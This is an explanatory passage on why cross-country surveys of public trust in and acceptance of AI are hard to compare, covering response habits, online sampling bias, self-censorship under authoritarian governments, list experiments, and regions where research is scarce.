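*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* notes that studies often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. A country could therefore rank high on trust in one study and low in another simply because one study's questions were about accuracy and the other's were about sharing personal data.

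### How people answer, and who gets to answer

People in some countries may be more prone than people in others to agree with most statements, a habit that may have affected the military survey. In the 35-country study, agreeing with any of the four statements meant accepting AI, so this habit would make a country look more willing to accept it.

In the 16-country study, countries differed most in how many people gave the same answer for all eight reasons. In Denmark, 27% accepted none of them and 14% accepted all, while in Italy 27% accepted all. The researchers counted "not sure" as a refusal, so some of the Danes who accepted none may have been unsure. A country where people readily admit that they don't know would then look more hostile to AI than it is.

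Online surveys cause a bigger problem where many people are offline. The 35-country study covered internet users and balanced its samples by age, gender and region, but educated city-dwellers were probably still overrepresented. Suppose half of a country's people are online, and 80% of them would accept an AI doctor, compared with 50% of those offline. The true national figure is 65%, but an online survey would find 80%. In a richer country where 95% are online and 60% of them would accept an AI doctor, an online survey would find 60%, which is almost exactly right. The surveys would show a gap of 20 points between the countries when the real gap is about 5.

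Answers are also harder to compare across countries when only some people answer a question. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 25 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. In countries where many people have never heard of AI, that result leaves out much of the population.

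People under authoritarian governments may also avoid criticising a technology that the state promotes. Chinese respondents in the military survey rated their trust in China to behave responsibly at 6.17 out of 7, and we can't tell from the survey how many were holding back criticism. They did express some concern about AI, leaning on average towards agreeing that uncontrolled AI could threaten humanity. Caution in the strictest countries is also unlikely to explain the whole link with democracy, because Kiss and Rosa-García still found the link when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

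A list experiment could reduce this problem. Researchers give a random half of respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as that the government should not let AI judge citizens. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing their answer to it.

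### Where evidence is scarcest

Research on attitudes to AI is concentrated in a few countries. Of the 251 works that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed, 28% covered the United States, 10% Germany, 9% the UK and 8% China. Australia, Japan, India and South Korea each had about 6%. None of these eight countries is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Only about a tenth of the works compared several countries. The reviewers searched with English terms, so they probably missed some research in other languages.

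Larger surveys fill only some of the gaps. The military survey included no country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, and it left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have recent experience of war. The OECD's 2025 survey included Brazil and Peru, but fieldwork there was too early to include the questions on AI. The 35-country study and the KPMG survey covered more of the world, but their questions were mostly about AI in general or its personal use.

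Researchers know least about how people in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and much of the Middle East would react to AI that makes government decisions. Many people there may have more reason than Europeans to welcome AI that replaces officials who ask for bribes, and more reason to fear that their government will use it to monitor opponents.
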